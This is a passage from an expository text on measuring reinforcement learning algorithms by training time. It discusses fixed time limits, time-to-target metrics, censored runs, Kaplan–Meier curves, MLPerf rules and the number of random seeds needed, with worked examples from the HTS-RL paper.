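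The evidence that HTS-RL outperforms IMPALA is much stronger, since HTS-RL scores at least 1.7 times as much in eleven of the twelve games. The paper's headline figure, an average reward 3.7 times as high, is the ratio of the two columns' sums. Star Gunner and KungFu Master make up 70% of the HTS-RL sum because their scores are on a larger scale. The average of the twelve separate ratios is 3.3.

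In the football experiments, HTS-RL ran PPO, and the time limit was how long IMPALA took to run 5 million steps. HTS-RL had the highest mean score in nine of the eleven scenarios, tied in one and scored below IMPALA in one.

### A limit that depends on the competition

The fastest method sets the time limit, so adding a faster method can change every score in the table. Suppose that A in the earlier example stops improving at 600 points. A finishes its million steps after 1,000 seconds, when B leads by 800 to 600. If we add C, which runs at 4,000 steps a second and finishes a million steps after 250 seconds, the limit drops to 250 seconds, when A leads B by 250 to 200. The order of A and B changes even though both behave as before, and it changes whether or not C learned anything.

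Liu and colleagues also never give their time limits in minutes. Anyone who wants to add a new algorithm to the table has to rerun IMPALA first, which gives a different limit on a different machine. It would have been better to choose one or two limits in advance, say one hour and four hours, and report them.

A time limit can also cut off a training schedule. Many programs lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, to zero by the last planned step. A2C and HTS-RL began these runs at a learning rate of 0.0007. With a linear schedule over 20 million steps, a run stopped at 10 million would still have a rate of 0.00035. Its policy would probably still be changing a good deal between evaluations, and its score would be lower and noisier than that of a run planned for 10 million steps. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring the training speed first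 and fitting the schedule to the number of steps the time limit allows. IMPALA was not affected in this experiment because the limit was its own finishing time.

### What the clock includes

*High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* does not specify whether training time includes the time spent on evaluation, which can change the result of a comparison. Suppose A takes 10 seconds to train for 10,000 steps and gains 10 points, while B takes 25 seconds and gains 20 points. A gains points faster. But if both pause for five seconds of evaluation after every 10,000 steps, and the pauses count, both gain 10 points every 15 seconds. With longer evaluations, B would win. Evaluating after a fixed number of steps takes up a larger share of the faster program's time, because it reaches each evaluation sooner.

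Some newer programs compile the training loop into optimised GPU code once, before training starts. If that takes a minute, it adds about 0.6% to a three-hour run but 10% to a ten-minute one. Hamed and colleagues calculated their time axis by measuring the average time per step over a representative stretch of training and multiplying it by the number of steps, which would normally leave out compilation time. That method also gives every run of an algorithm the same speed, so it can't show whether some runs were slower than others.

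### Same algorithm, different code

A2C is one algorithm, but its speed depends on who wrote the program. Liu and colleagues timed four implementations on the twelve games, each with 16 environment processes and one GPU. Averaged over the games, their figures come to:

| Implementation of A2C | Steps per second | Time for 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Baselines | 1,005 | 5.5 hours |
| Kostrikov | 1,456 | 3.8 hours |
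| rlpyt | 1,882 | 3.0 hours |
| HTS-RL | 2,302 | 2.4 hours |

The A2C scores in the Atari table come from Kostrikov's code. HTS-RL is 58% faster than that code, but only 22% faster than rlpyt. With rlpyt, A2C would have had 29% more steps within the time limit and might have beaten HTS-RL in some of the games that HTS-RL won narrowly. A NeurIPS reviewer of *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* complained that Kostrikov's code wasn't written for speed. The reviewer also called the PPO throughput graph unfair and asked for a faster parallel version of PPO. HTS-RL would probably still beat that version, but by much less.

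Some later researchers have sped up the baseline themselves. *WarpSAC* (2026), which presents a method for training robots in GPU simulators, added compilation and lower-precision arithmetic to a standard PPO program before timing it, because its own method already used both.

The machine matters as well, and it can change which program is faster. Weng, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *EnvPool*, measured how many frames of the Atari game Pong several programs could simulate per second, with random actions and no learning:

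| Program | Laptop, 12 cores | Workstation, 32 cores | DGX-A100, 256 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 4,893 | 7,914 | 4,640 |
| Python subprocesses | 15,863 | 47,699 | 71,943 |
| Sample Factory | 28,216 | 138,847 | 707,494 |
| EnvPool, synchronous | 37,396 | 133,824 | 427,851 |

EnvPool's synchronous mode is a third faster than Sample Factory on the laptop but much slower on the largest machine. EnvPool's asynchronous mode is the fastest on all three machines. The simple loop uses only one of the largest machine's 256 cores and runs slightly slower there than on the laptop. A final-time score therefore measures the combination of algorithm, program and machine.

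### More steps per second, less learning per step

Throughput is a poor substitute for a score, although it is easy to measure and produces impressive numbers. *Highly Parallelized Reinforcement Learning Training with Relaxed Assignment Dependencies* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents TianJi, a distributed training system whose parts exchange data without waiting for each other. On eight computers, TianJi had 7.13 times the throughput of an earlier system, XingTian, but converged only 1.6 times as fast. If both figures describe the same runs, TianJi needed about 4.5 times as many steps as XingTian to converge. This was despite a safeguard against stale data, which is designed to match the rate at which actors produce data to the rate at which the learner uses it.

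Parallel simulation can reduce learning per step even without stale data. In *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train an agent to steer tiny magnetic robots through simulated blood vessels. Going from 128 environments and a batch of 8,192 steps to 8,192 environments and a batch of 196,608 raised throughput from 11,815 to 228,117 steps a second. But PPO updates its network once per batch, and at a fixed batch size, more environments mean fewer consecutive steps from each. When there were too few, the returns after 1,000 updates fell. Sun and colleagues chose 4,096 environments, which gave 48 steps from each per batch and about 190,000 steps a second. The agent solved their hardest test scenario after 194 seconds of training.

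Extra computation per step can also be worth the added time. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026) includes a method that calculates gradients through the fluid simulator. The method learns from few steps, but it took 1.5 to 2 times as long to train as standard algorithms. If those times are for equal numbers of steps, it has to learn up to twice as much per step to match them in the same training time.

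### How recent papers report time

As GPU simulators cut robot training from hours to minutes, papers began stating the training time in their abstracts and even their titles. The main result of *FastTD3* (2025) is that it solves a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on one A100 GPU. The fifteen minutes in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) is the time to train walking policies on one RTX 4090, while policies that track whole-body movements used four L40S GPUs.

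Naming the GPU is necessary, but it doesn't make times from different papers comparable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, reported that their algorithm taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes, against about three hours for PPO. Later that year, *WarpSAC* reported about 55 minutes for FlashSAC on a flat-ground task with the same robot, and 35 for its own method. The two papers used different GPUs, training set-ups and standards for success. Both FlashSAC times may be right, but a reader who compared WarpSAC's 35 minutes with FlashSAC's published 20 would wrongly conclude that FlashSAC was faster.

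Rerunning the competing method on the same machine solves most of this. *FastDSAC* (2026) reruns FastTD3 on the same RTX 4090 and processor as FastDSAC, and notes that the times differ from those originally reported on an A100. Over nine tasks, FastTD3 took 20.21 hours and FastDSAC took 22.28, so FastDSAC needs better scores to justify a 10% longer run.

Other papers allow unequal numbers of steps and justify this by reporting training time. *RobustRLlib* (2026) gives PPO 2 million steps, more than its more sample-efficient competitors, and publishes the training hours to show that PPO gained no advantage in time. Kim and colleagues favored PPO even more in their GPU-simulator tests, giving it 200 million steps to FlashSAC's 50 million and about three times the computation. This makes FlashSAC's better final scores on the harder tasks more convincing.

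The definition of training time still varies:

| Source | What the time covers | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hamed and colleagues | Number of steps × average time per step | A100 |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulation and data storage, plus the network's calculations and updates | RTX 5090 |
| *WarpSAC* | The whole run, including logging and evaluation | A800 |
| *RobustRLlib* | From the start of training until the program saves the checkpoint | H100 |

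All four papers also give step budgets or learning curves against steps, so readers can find the hardware, steps and time in each paper, though rarely in the abstract. The most useful format is a pair of learning curves, one against steps and one against time, because readers can then apply any limit to either. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) plots both, and for a four-legged robot it also compares two GPU simulators, MJX and MuJoCo Warp. Both were much faster with about 8,000 environments than the standard set-up, but their speeds differed, so the choice of simulator alone can change a final-time score.

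### Steps, time, energy and money

A limit on training time does not account for how many GPUs a system uses. Suppose one system trains for an hour on eight GPUs and another reaches the same score in six hours on one. At an assumed $2 and 0.5 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, the faster system costs $16 and uses 4 kilowatt-hours, while the slower one costs $12 and uses 3.

| Budget | Suits | Leaves out |
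|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Physical robots and slow simulators, where data are scarce | Computation per step |
| Time | Researchers waiting for a result on a given machine | The size of the machine |
| Energy | Comparisons of electricity use or emissions | Waiting time and the price of hardware |
| Money | Choosing between rented machines | Waiting time; prices also change |

On a single machine, time, money and energy mostly rise together. For *CRAX*, a benchmark for learning under safety constraints, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each agent for 500 million steps, usually with ten seeds. They estimate that the full set of experiments takes two weeks on one H100 GPU, and that the equivalent on the older, CPU-based Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. Assuming a machine rents for $3 an hour, that is about $1,000 for CRAX and $25,000 for Safety-Gymnasium.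 The real difference in cost could be smaller, because Safety-Gymnasium could run on a cheaper machine.

If a paper reports the GPU model, the number of GPUs and the training hours, readers can work out the cost at current prices. A price alone goes out of date, and readers can't work out the hours from it without knowing the machine's rental price at the time.

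## The required-time metric: how long it takes to reach a target score

Instead of fixing the training time and comparing scores, an experimenter can fix a score and compare training times. The required-time metric is the time an algorithm needs before the running average of its most recent 100 evaluation episodes, ten for each of the last ten policies, reaches a chosen target. If $A(t)$ is that running average after $t$ minutes and $R$ is the target, then

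$$T(R) = \min\{t : A(t) \ge R\}.$$

The final-time metric comes from the same curve, because with a time limit $L$ it is simply $A(L)$. Suppose one run produces these averages:

| Minutes of training | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 150 | 400 | 620 | 700 | 730 | 745 |

With a limit of 40 minutes, the final-time metric is 700, which the experimenter finds on a graph by going straight up from minute 40 to the curve. With a target score of 600, the required time is 30 minutes, which the experimenter finds by going across from 600 to the curve. In *COCO*, a guide to comparing optimisation programs, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) call the first method a vertical cut, or fixed-budget approach, and the second a horizontal cut, or fixed-target approach.

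They prefer the horizontal cut because ratios of times are easy to interpret. "Twice as fast" means the same on every task, whereas doubling the score may be trivial on one task and impossible on another. This is an advantage over averaging raw scores, as in HTS-RL's 3.7-fold figure on Atari.

But required times are very sensitive to noise where the curve is flat. An error of $\varepsilon$ points in the running average shifts the crossing by roughly $\varepsilon$ divided by the slope. Between minutes 10 and 20 the example run gains 25 points a minute, so an error of 30 points shifts the crossing by about a minute. Between minutes 50 and 60 it gains 1.5 points a minute, and the same error shifts the crossing by 20 minutes.

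The spacing of evaluations also limits the metric's precision. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) applies the same formula to learning curves with one evaluation after every 1% of training, so it can't detect smaller differences. If the agent improves steadily, averaging over ten policies also makes the score lag behind the newest policy's by 4.5 evaluation intervals, or nine minutes with an evaluation every two minutes.

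### Required times on Atari and in football

*High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* reports required times for two targets per task. On Atari, the targets are 40% and 80% of the A2C scores OpenAI published for its own code. The times below are in minutes, with the lower target first. A dash means the method did not reach the target within 20 million steps.

| Game | Targets | HTS-RL (A2C) | A2C | IMPALA |
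|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 480 / 960 | **18.9** / 116.8 | 28.9 / **62.1** | – / – |
| Beam Rider | 1600 / 3200 | **10.3** / **30.9** | 32.1 / 54.5 | 36.4 / 60.4 |
| Breakout | 160 / 320 | **17.7** / **38.9** | 21.7 / 43.5 | 77.8 / – |
| Frostbite | 104 / 208 | **3.4** / **6.8** | 5.0 / 10.0 | – / – |
| James Bond | 200 / 400 | **21.8** / **31.1** | 39.4 / 49.2 | – / – |
| Krull | 3600 / 7200 | **7.5** / 37.6 | 13.9 / **37.0** | – / – |
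| KungFu Master | 15200 / 30420 | **18.8** / **118.1** | 39.5 / 192.6 | – / – |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 880 / 1760 | **22.9** / **94.3** | 49.3 / 160.3 | 75.8 / – |
| Q*bert | 4000 / 8000 | **52.2** / **67.7** | 53.3 / 83.8 | 94.2 / – |
| Seaquest | 640 / 1280 | **4.0** / **17.2** | 6.7 / 28.4 | – / – |
| Space Invaders | 240 / 480 | **6.9** / 21.8 | 14.1 / 26.4 | 9.65 / **19.9** |
| Star Gunner | 8400 / 16800 | **17.8** / **25.4** | 28.7 / 41.1 | 47.1 / – |

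HTS-RL is the fastest to the lower target in all twelve games and to the higher target in nine.

An episode in these Google Research Football practice scenarios ends when a team scores, so the maximum return is 1. The targets are average scores of 0.4 and 0.8, and the step limit is 5 million.

| Scenario | HTS-RL (PPO) | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty goal, close | **1.0** / **2.0** | 5.4 / 15.5 | 1.7 / 2.6 |
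| Empty goal | **2.0** / **3.9** | 12.8 / 19.2 | 8.4 / 11.7 |
| Run to score | **6.3** / **11.4** | 16.2 / 32.5 | 27.0 / 34.6 |
| Run to score, with keeper | **11.5** / **18.8** | 51.2 / 68.2 | 52.3 / – |
| Pass and shoot, with keeper | **38.8** / – | 70.0 / – | – / – |
| Run, pass and shoot, with keeper | **13.5** / 27.1 | 45.2 / 90.8 | 22.3 / **25.4** |
| 3 against 1, with keeper | **15.9** / **25.6** | 67.4 / 144.2 | – / – |
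| Corner | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| Counterattack, easy | **91.3** / – | 223.2 / – | – / – |
| Counterattack, hard | **61.8** / – | 383.4 / – | – / – |
| 11 against 11, lazy opponents | **14.4** / **72.1** | 95.8 / 260.9 | 58.2 / – |

HTS-RL reaches the 0.4 target first in ten of the eleven scenarios, and no method reaches it in the corner scenario. In seven scenarios at least one method reaches 0.8, and HTS-RL is first in six of them. Liu and colleagues' claim that HTS-RL "consistently needs less time" holds for the lower targets, but another method reaches the higher target faster in three Atari games and one football scenario.

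### How the target can decide the winner

The largest reversal is in Bank Heist, where HTS-RL reaches 480 points 1.5 times as fast as A2C but reaches 960 points about half as fast.

Converting minutes into steps helps explain this. Liu and colleagues measured 1,382 steps a second for A2C in this game and 2,111 for HTS-RL. At those speeds, both programs took 2.4 million steps to reach 480, as expected since they run nearly the same algorithm. To reach 960, A2C took 5.1 million steps and HTS-RL took 14.8 million. Chance seems a likelier explanation for this gap than HTS-RL's slightly delayed updates slowing learning late in training, because in KungFu Master both programs took between 17 and 18 million steps to reach the higher target.

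The final-time scores in Bank Heist were 942 for HTS-RL and 775 for A2C, so 960 is probably near the level where the curves flatten. A2C may also have lost its high score soon after reaching it. IMPALA set the time limit, which is unknown for Bank Heist, but in Breakout IMPALA was still training after 77 minutes. If the Bank Heist limit was similar, A2C reached 960 well before it and then fell back to 775.

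Researchers had already faced the problem of choosing a target in transfer learning, where an agent trains on one task to learn another faster. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Taylor and Stone (2009) include "time to threshold" among five measures of transfer, but warn that the threshold may be arbitrary and that a method's apparent benefit depends on it. According to the 2020 survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the threshold also affects whether the measure captures mastery of the new task or generalisation from the old one.

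Taylor and Stone suggest using a range of thresholds, which gives a curve of time against threshold instead of a single number. Liu and colleagues' plots of score against time contain this curve with its axes swapped, so readers can read off the time to reach other targets.

Experimenters can derive a few fixed targets from a reference algorithm. Hansen and colleagues choose several budgets and, for each one, find the easiest target that the reference algorithm takes longer than the budget to reach on average. Any algorithm that reaches the target within the budget has beaten the reference. Liu and colleagues also take their Atari targets from a reference, OpenAI's published scores, which leaves less room to pick a favourable target after seeing the results. But a fixed percentage of a published score can still fall on the flat part of a learning curve, as it probably did in Bank Heist.

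Required times are also hard to compare when each run has its own target. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search, on a simple catching game. Each run's target depended on the level that run attained. With a high learning rate, the agent met its target after about 133,400 interactions and finished at 0.974, on a scale where 1 is the best possible play. With a low learning rate, it needed about 500,200 interactions but finished at 0.995. The first agent learned faster, but its target was easier, so the ratio of the two times isn't a speed-up.

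In transfer learning, the required time also depends on whether practice on an earlier task counts. Suppose an agent needs 50 minutes to reach the target from scratch, or 20 minutes after 40 minutes of practice on another task. Transfer saves 30 minutes if the practice is treated as already done, but adds 10 if its time is counted. Taylor and Stone accept both ways of counting, for different purposes, and note that most of the methods they survey leave out the practice time.

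### Turning five runs into one time

Each entry in the HTS-RL tables is a single time without an interval, although every method had five runs. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they combined the runs. They may have averaged the five learning curves and recorded when the average crossed the target, or found each run's crossing time and averaged those. The two methods can give very different times.

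Suppose five football agents each jump from a score of 0 to 1 when they discover how to beat the keeper, at minutes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90. Their average score rises in steps of 0.2, reaching 0.4 at minute 20 and 0.8 at minute 40. But the agents take 38 minutes on average to reach either target, because each agent passes both at the same moment.

If the fifth agent never learns, the averaged curve still reaches 0.8 at minute 40, and the table doesn't show the failure. The average of the five crossing times is undefined, because one run never crosses. A dash in the table is also ambiguous. If three runs are perfect and two fail, the averaged curve stops at 0.6 and the table shows a dash for 0.8, even though most runs reached it.

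The crossing times of individual runs are more useful to someone who plans to train one agent and wait for it to reach the target. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting individual runs as well as the average. With five runs, the simplest solution is to print all five times.

Later papers have the same gap. He and colleagues measured how long TianJi took to reach a given reward, averaged over 100 episodes. They call this the "final time", which is easy to confuse with the final-time metric. On CartPole, with a target of 300, TianJi was up to 4.36 times faster than the training library RLlib. This is a single ratio, from the number of actors that gave the largest gain, and it has no interval, so readers can't tell how much of the speed-up would remain if the experiment were repeated.

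### Crossing the target by luck

Noise in the evaluations tends to make required times too short. The measurement ends the first time a score reaches the target, so one lucky evaluation can end it too early, whereas an unlucky one only delays the crossing until a later evaluation.

The earlier example of 1,000 equally good policies, each with a true average return of 3,000, shows how large the effect can be. An average over 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 40 there, so it exceeds a target of 3,100 with a probability of only 0.6%. But the run contains 100 separate blocks of ten policies, and the chance that at least one block reaches 3,100 is

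$$1 - (1-0.0062)^{100} \approx 46\%.$$

The true chance is higher, because the running average also covers the overlapping blocks in between. So about half of such runs, or more, would be recorded as reaching a score that none of their policies achieves on average. A single policy's average over ten episodes exceeds 3,100 about 21% of the time, so without the running average, 20 evaluations would be enough for a 99% chance of a false crossing.

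More frequent evaluation gives a run more chances to reach the target score by luck, so a fair comparison evaluates every algorithm on the same schedule. Erratic policies also make early crossings more likely, though their high scores may be real for a while. IMPALA took 75.8 minutes to reach 880 points in Ms. Pac-Man but finished training at 807. In the football scenario "run to score, with keeper", it reached 0.4 after 52.3 minutes but finished at 0.03. A reader who saw only the required-time table would conclude that IMPALA had learned this scenario about as fast as PPO.

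Requiring several good evaluations in a row helps but isn't always enough, as the 8 changed verdicts in Reveron-Fonseca's audit showed. A stricter rule would retest the ten policies on 100 fresh episodes whenever the average crosses the target, and keep counting time if they fail. In the example, each retest would wrongly confirm the crossing only 0.6% of the time. Reporting the final score beside the required time takes no extra work and would have revealed the problem with the IMPALA result.

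### Runs that never reach the target

Statisticians call a run *censored* if it stops at the time limit without reaching the target, because we know only that its required time is longer than the limit. Suppose two algorithms have five runs each and a limit of 100 minutes. A reaches the target in three runs, after 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and fails in the other two. B reaches it in all five, after 50, 50, 55, 55 and 60 minutes.

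| Summary | A | B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the successful runs | 25 | 54 | A |
| Median of all five runs | 30 | 55 | A |
| Mean, counting each failure as 100 minutes | 55 | 54 | B |
| Total time divided by number of successes | 91.7 | 54 | B |

The mean of the successful runs ignores failures, so an algorithm that succeeded once in 20 minutes and failed four times would score better still. The median is safer because it counts failures as very long times, and it doesn't depend on the time limit as long as more than half the runs succeed. But the median would still be 30 minutes if A's last two runs had succeeded after 31 minutes instead of failing.

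Counting a failure as 100 minutes treats it as a success at the last moment, so the result depends on the limit. With a limit of 200 minutes and the same two failures, A's mean would be 95. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of robots finding their way around obstacles, for example, counts each failed trip as the full time limit of 3,600 seconds and attributes one competitor's poor average to that large limit.

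The last row of the table is the *expected running time*, which researchers use to compare black-box optimisation programs, meaning programs that can test solutions but can't see the formula behind the scores. Hansen and colleagues trace it to work by Price in 1997 and by Auger and Hansen in 2005. It estimates how long a user would wait in total by starting a new run after every failure until one succeeds. For $r$ runs with a shared limit $B$, of which $s$ succeed, *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) gives the formula

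$$\text{ERT} = \frac{r-s}{s}\,B + \text{mean time of the successful runs}.$$

For A this is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 100 + 25 = 91.7$ minutes. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) notes that the value does not exist when every run fails and that it is sensitive to the stopping rule. It also describes a variant, SP1, which assumes that failed runs last as long as successful ones on average. SP1 would give A $25/0.6 = 41.7$ minutes and make A the winner again.

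Waiting 100 minutes for A is a poor strategy, however, because its successful runs all finished within 30. A user who gave up after 30 minutes and started again would need $(75 + 60)/3 = 45$ minutes on average, less than B's 54. This estimate is a little optimistic because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results. Hansen and colleagues consider it reasonable for the result to depend on the stopping rule when the rule is part of the algorithm. They warn that if the experimenter imposed the limit only for the benchmark, the result is likely to be too pessimistic when fewer than half the runs succeed.

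Expected running time also suits optimisation, the field it comes from, better than reinforcement learning. Without noise, an optimiser that reaches the target has found a good enough solution and can keep it, but a reinforcement learning agent may have reached the target only through one of the lucky crossings described above.

### Kaplan–Meier curves

A *Kaplan–Meier curve* displays the successes and failures together by estimating the share of runs that have not yet reached the target at each time. *Too much information* (2022) uses it for programs that solve logic problems, some of which the experimenters had to stop early. The formula is

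$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where the $t_i$ are the times at which at least one run succeeded, $d_i$ is the number of runs that succeeded at that time, and $n_i$ is the number still training and unsuccessful just before it.

| Algorithm | Minute | Still training | Succeed | Share not yet successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| A | 25 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
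| A | 30 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| B | 50 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 = 60% |
| B | 55 | 3 | 2 | 60% × 1/3 = 20% |
| B | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A's curve drops early, then stays at 40% until the limit. B's stays at 100% until minute 50 and falls to zero by minute 60. The curves cross at minute 55, so A is better for a user with half an hour, and B is better for a user who needs the first attempt to work.

All the summaries in the earlier table can be computed from these curves. The median is the time at which a curve first falls to 50% or below. The area under a curve up to the limit is the mean with failures counted as 100 minutes, which statisticians call the *restricted mean*. Dividing this by the share of successful runs gives the expected running time, $55/0.6 = 91.7$ minutes. If the restricted mean is calculated up to minute 60 instead of minute 100, A is faster, at 39 minutes to 54.

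The same disagreements occur in real data. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) plots such curves for four robot-control models that move objects between bins, using time per object rather than training time. One model, ACT, ranked third on a measure based on the restricted mean but first on the probability of beating a human's time in a random pairing.

Arkhangelskiy also separates two kinds of failure. An attempt is censored if the robot is still working when time runs out, but counts as taking infinitely long if the robot has dropped an object beyond reach. The same distinction could apply to training runs, because a run that was still improving at the limit might have succeeded later, but one whose network weights have become invalid numbers never will.

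When all runs share one limit, as here, the Kaplan–Meier curve is just the fraction of runs without a success so far. The formula matters when runs stop at different times. Suppose one of A's failed runs had stopped at minute 22 because of a power cut. It would drop out of $n_i$ from then on, and the estimated share of successes by minute 30 would rise from 60% to 73%. This estimate is valid only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the agent's progress. If the experimenter had stopped the run because it looked hopeless, the estimate would be too high.

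A dash in the HTS-RL tables means that a method did not reach the target score before training ended. Liu and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of steps, so faster methods had less time to reach the target. On Atari, IMPALA finished its 20 million steps soonest, so a dash in its column represents the shortest training time. Liu and colleagues could have shown this by replacing each dash with "more than" and the actual training time.

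One of IMPALA's dashes may be a mistake. For the hard counterattack, the required-time table has dashes and the final-time table has a score of 0.00, but a third table in the same appendix lists 0.50 after 5 million steps, which is above the lower target.

With five runs per algorithm, a Kaplan–Meier curve is only a rough estimate. If algorithms A and B were equally reliable and two of the ten runs failed, both would be A's 22% of the time. Hansen and colleagues point out that even the difference between 4 successes in 15 runs and none in 15 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

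### Time-to-accuracy benchmarks

Other areas of machine learning use required time to compare whole training systems. DAWNBench, a competition that ended in April 2018, measured how long entrants took to train an image classifier that included the right label in its top five guesses for 93% of ImageNet images. The organisers chose this measure, *time-to-accuracy*, because many ways of processing data faster also make the model learn less from it.

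Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, reran the best entries, usually five times each. The times varied by at most 12.2% of their mean, but one entry reached the target in only 80% of its runs and another in only 60%. The second entry's times varied by 11.2%. If that figure covers only the three successful runs, it doesn't reflect the entry's main weakness, which is how often it missed the target.

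Coleman and colleagues also looked at results from MLPerf, a larger benchmark that started later in 2018, to find the source of the variation. For one translation model, each pass through the data took 56.2 ± 0.4 seconds, but the number of passes needed was 7.2 ± 2.1. The hardware's speed was very consistent, so nearly all the variation came from learning.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) sets out detailed rules for measuring these times. The clock starts when the system first touches the data, and entrants may exclude up to 20 minutes of model creation. The targets are close to the best known results, partly because accuracy fluctuates more early in training. In reinforcement learning, a high target doesn't always avoid these fluctuations, because many agents remain unstable until the end of training.

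For each MLPerf result, the organisers drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. This reduces the influence of a run that reaches the target early by luck, but it could also hide a failure. If A in the earlier example had failed only once, the failed run would count as its slowest and be dropped.

MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, describes another safeguard in *Benchmark Suite Results*. If a system reaches the target in fewer passes than the reference program with the same settings, the organisers adjust its time to the expected number of passes. This works for comparing hardware, where learning in fewer passes is probably luck. Comparisons of learning algorithms can't use the rule, because learning from less data may be the improvement a researcher wants to measure.

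MLPerf's first version included one reinforcement-learning task, MiniGo, in which a program learned Go on a small board by playing against itself. The target was to predict 40% of the moves in human reference games. Mattson and colleagues found that the amount of training needed to reach it varied considerably, even between runs with the same seed. Based on how much the reference programs varied, they set the number of runs at five for vision tasks and ten for all others, including MiniGo. With ten runs, they expected 90% of results from the same system to be within 10% of each other.

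## How many random seeds a comparison needs

Researchers comparing two new algorithms usually have no reference programs like MLPerf's to help them set the number of runs, and five runs of each can be badly misleading. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far the policy moves at each update, ten times on HalfCheetah and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test between the two groups, over all of training, gave p = 0.0016. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two algorithms are equally good.

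Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and one of those puts the five best runs together. The experiment therefore shows that a striking split can occur, but not that it occurs often. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, met the same problem when they ran the same DDPG code on Half-Cheetah under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", five times each. They scored every run with the final metric. Algo1 came out ahead with p = 0.031, and the 95% bootstrap interval for its lead ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

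### False alarms and missed differences

The DDPG result is a *false positive*, meaning that the test showed a difference between algorithms that do not differ. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05, which should limit the *false positive rate* to 5%, or one in 20 comparisons of equal algorithms.

A test can also miss a real difference. Its *statistical power* is the probability that it detects one of a given size, and experimenters commonly aim for 80%. Power depends on the number of runs and on the *effect size*, which is the true difference between the means, $\Delta$, divided by the standard deviation across runs, $\sigma$. A lead of 500 points is an effect of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1,000 points, and an effect of 5 if it is 100. A stricter threshold for p reduces false positives but also reduces power. Improving both requires more runs or less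 variation between runs.

The chance of a false positive grows with the number of tests. If an experimenter compares two equally good algorithms on twelve Atari games and tests each game separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$. Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For twelve games, the threshold falls to about 0.004, and keeping 80% power in each game then requires about 75% more runs.

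### Welch's t-test

Colas and colleagues recommend *Welch's t-test* for comparing two algorithms. It divides the difference between the sample means by the standard error of that difference:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two samples and $N_1$ and $N_2$ the numbers of runs. How large $t$ must be to count as significant depends on the *degrees of freedom*, a measure of how much information the samples hold about the spread:

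$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{N_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_1^4}{N_1^2(N_1-1)} + \dfrac{s_2^4}{N_2^2(N_2-1)}}.$$

Their second example compares two versions of DDPG that really do differ, one with noise on the actions and one with noise on the weights. Five runs each on Half-Cheetah gave means of 3,523 and 4,905 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference of 1,382 has a standard error of 745, so $t = 1.85$. With 7.4 degrees of freedom, a two-sided test at 5% requires about 2.34, so the difference is not significant (p = 0.10).

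Student's t-test assumes that both algorithms have the same spread, which can make a result look stronger than it is. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two starting points for training a model with reinforcement learning to answer questions about images. Over three runs each, one start reached 69.58% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the other reached 67.47% with a standard deviation of 1.08. Both Student's and Welch's tests give $t = 3.3$. Student's test uses four degrees of freedom and gives p = 0.03. But nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three runs of the more variable start, so Welch's test uses only 2.1 degrees of freedom, and p rises to about 0.07.

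Both tests also assume that scores are roughly normally distributed. In simulations for their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues found that the false positive rate of Welch's test could rise to about 10% when one algorithm's scores were strongly skewed, however many runs they used. They suggest a significance threshold of 0.01 in doubtful cases, which requires about 50% more runs for the same power.

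Tests that use only the ranking of the runs are a common alternative, but they also have problems. With three runs per algorithm, the Mann–Whitney test can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. When Colas and colleagues used it to compare a skewed distribution with a symmetric one, its false positive rate was high and rose with the number of runs. They also reject the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Henderson and colleagues had recommended, because it detects any difference between two distributions and doesn't establish which algorithm is better.

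### From a difference to a number of runs

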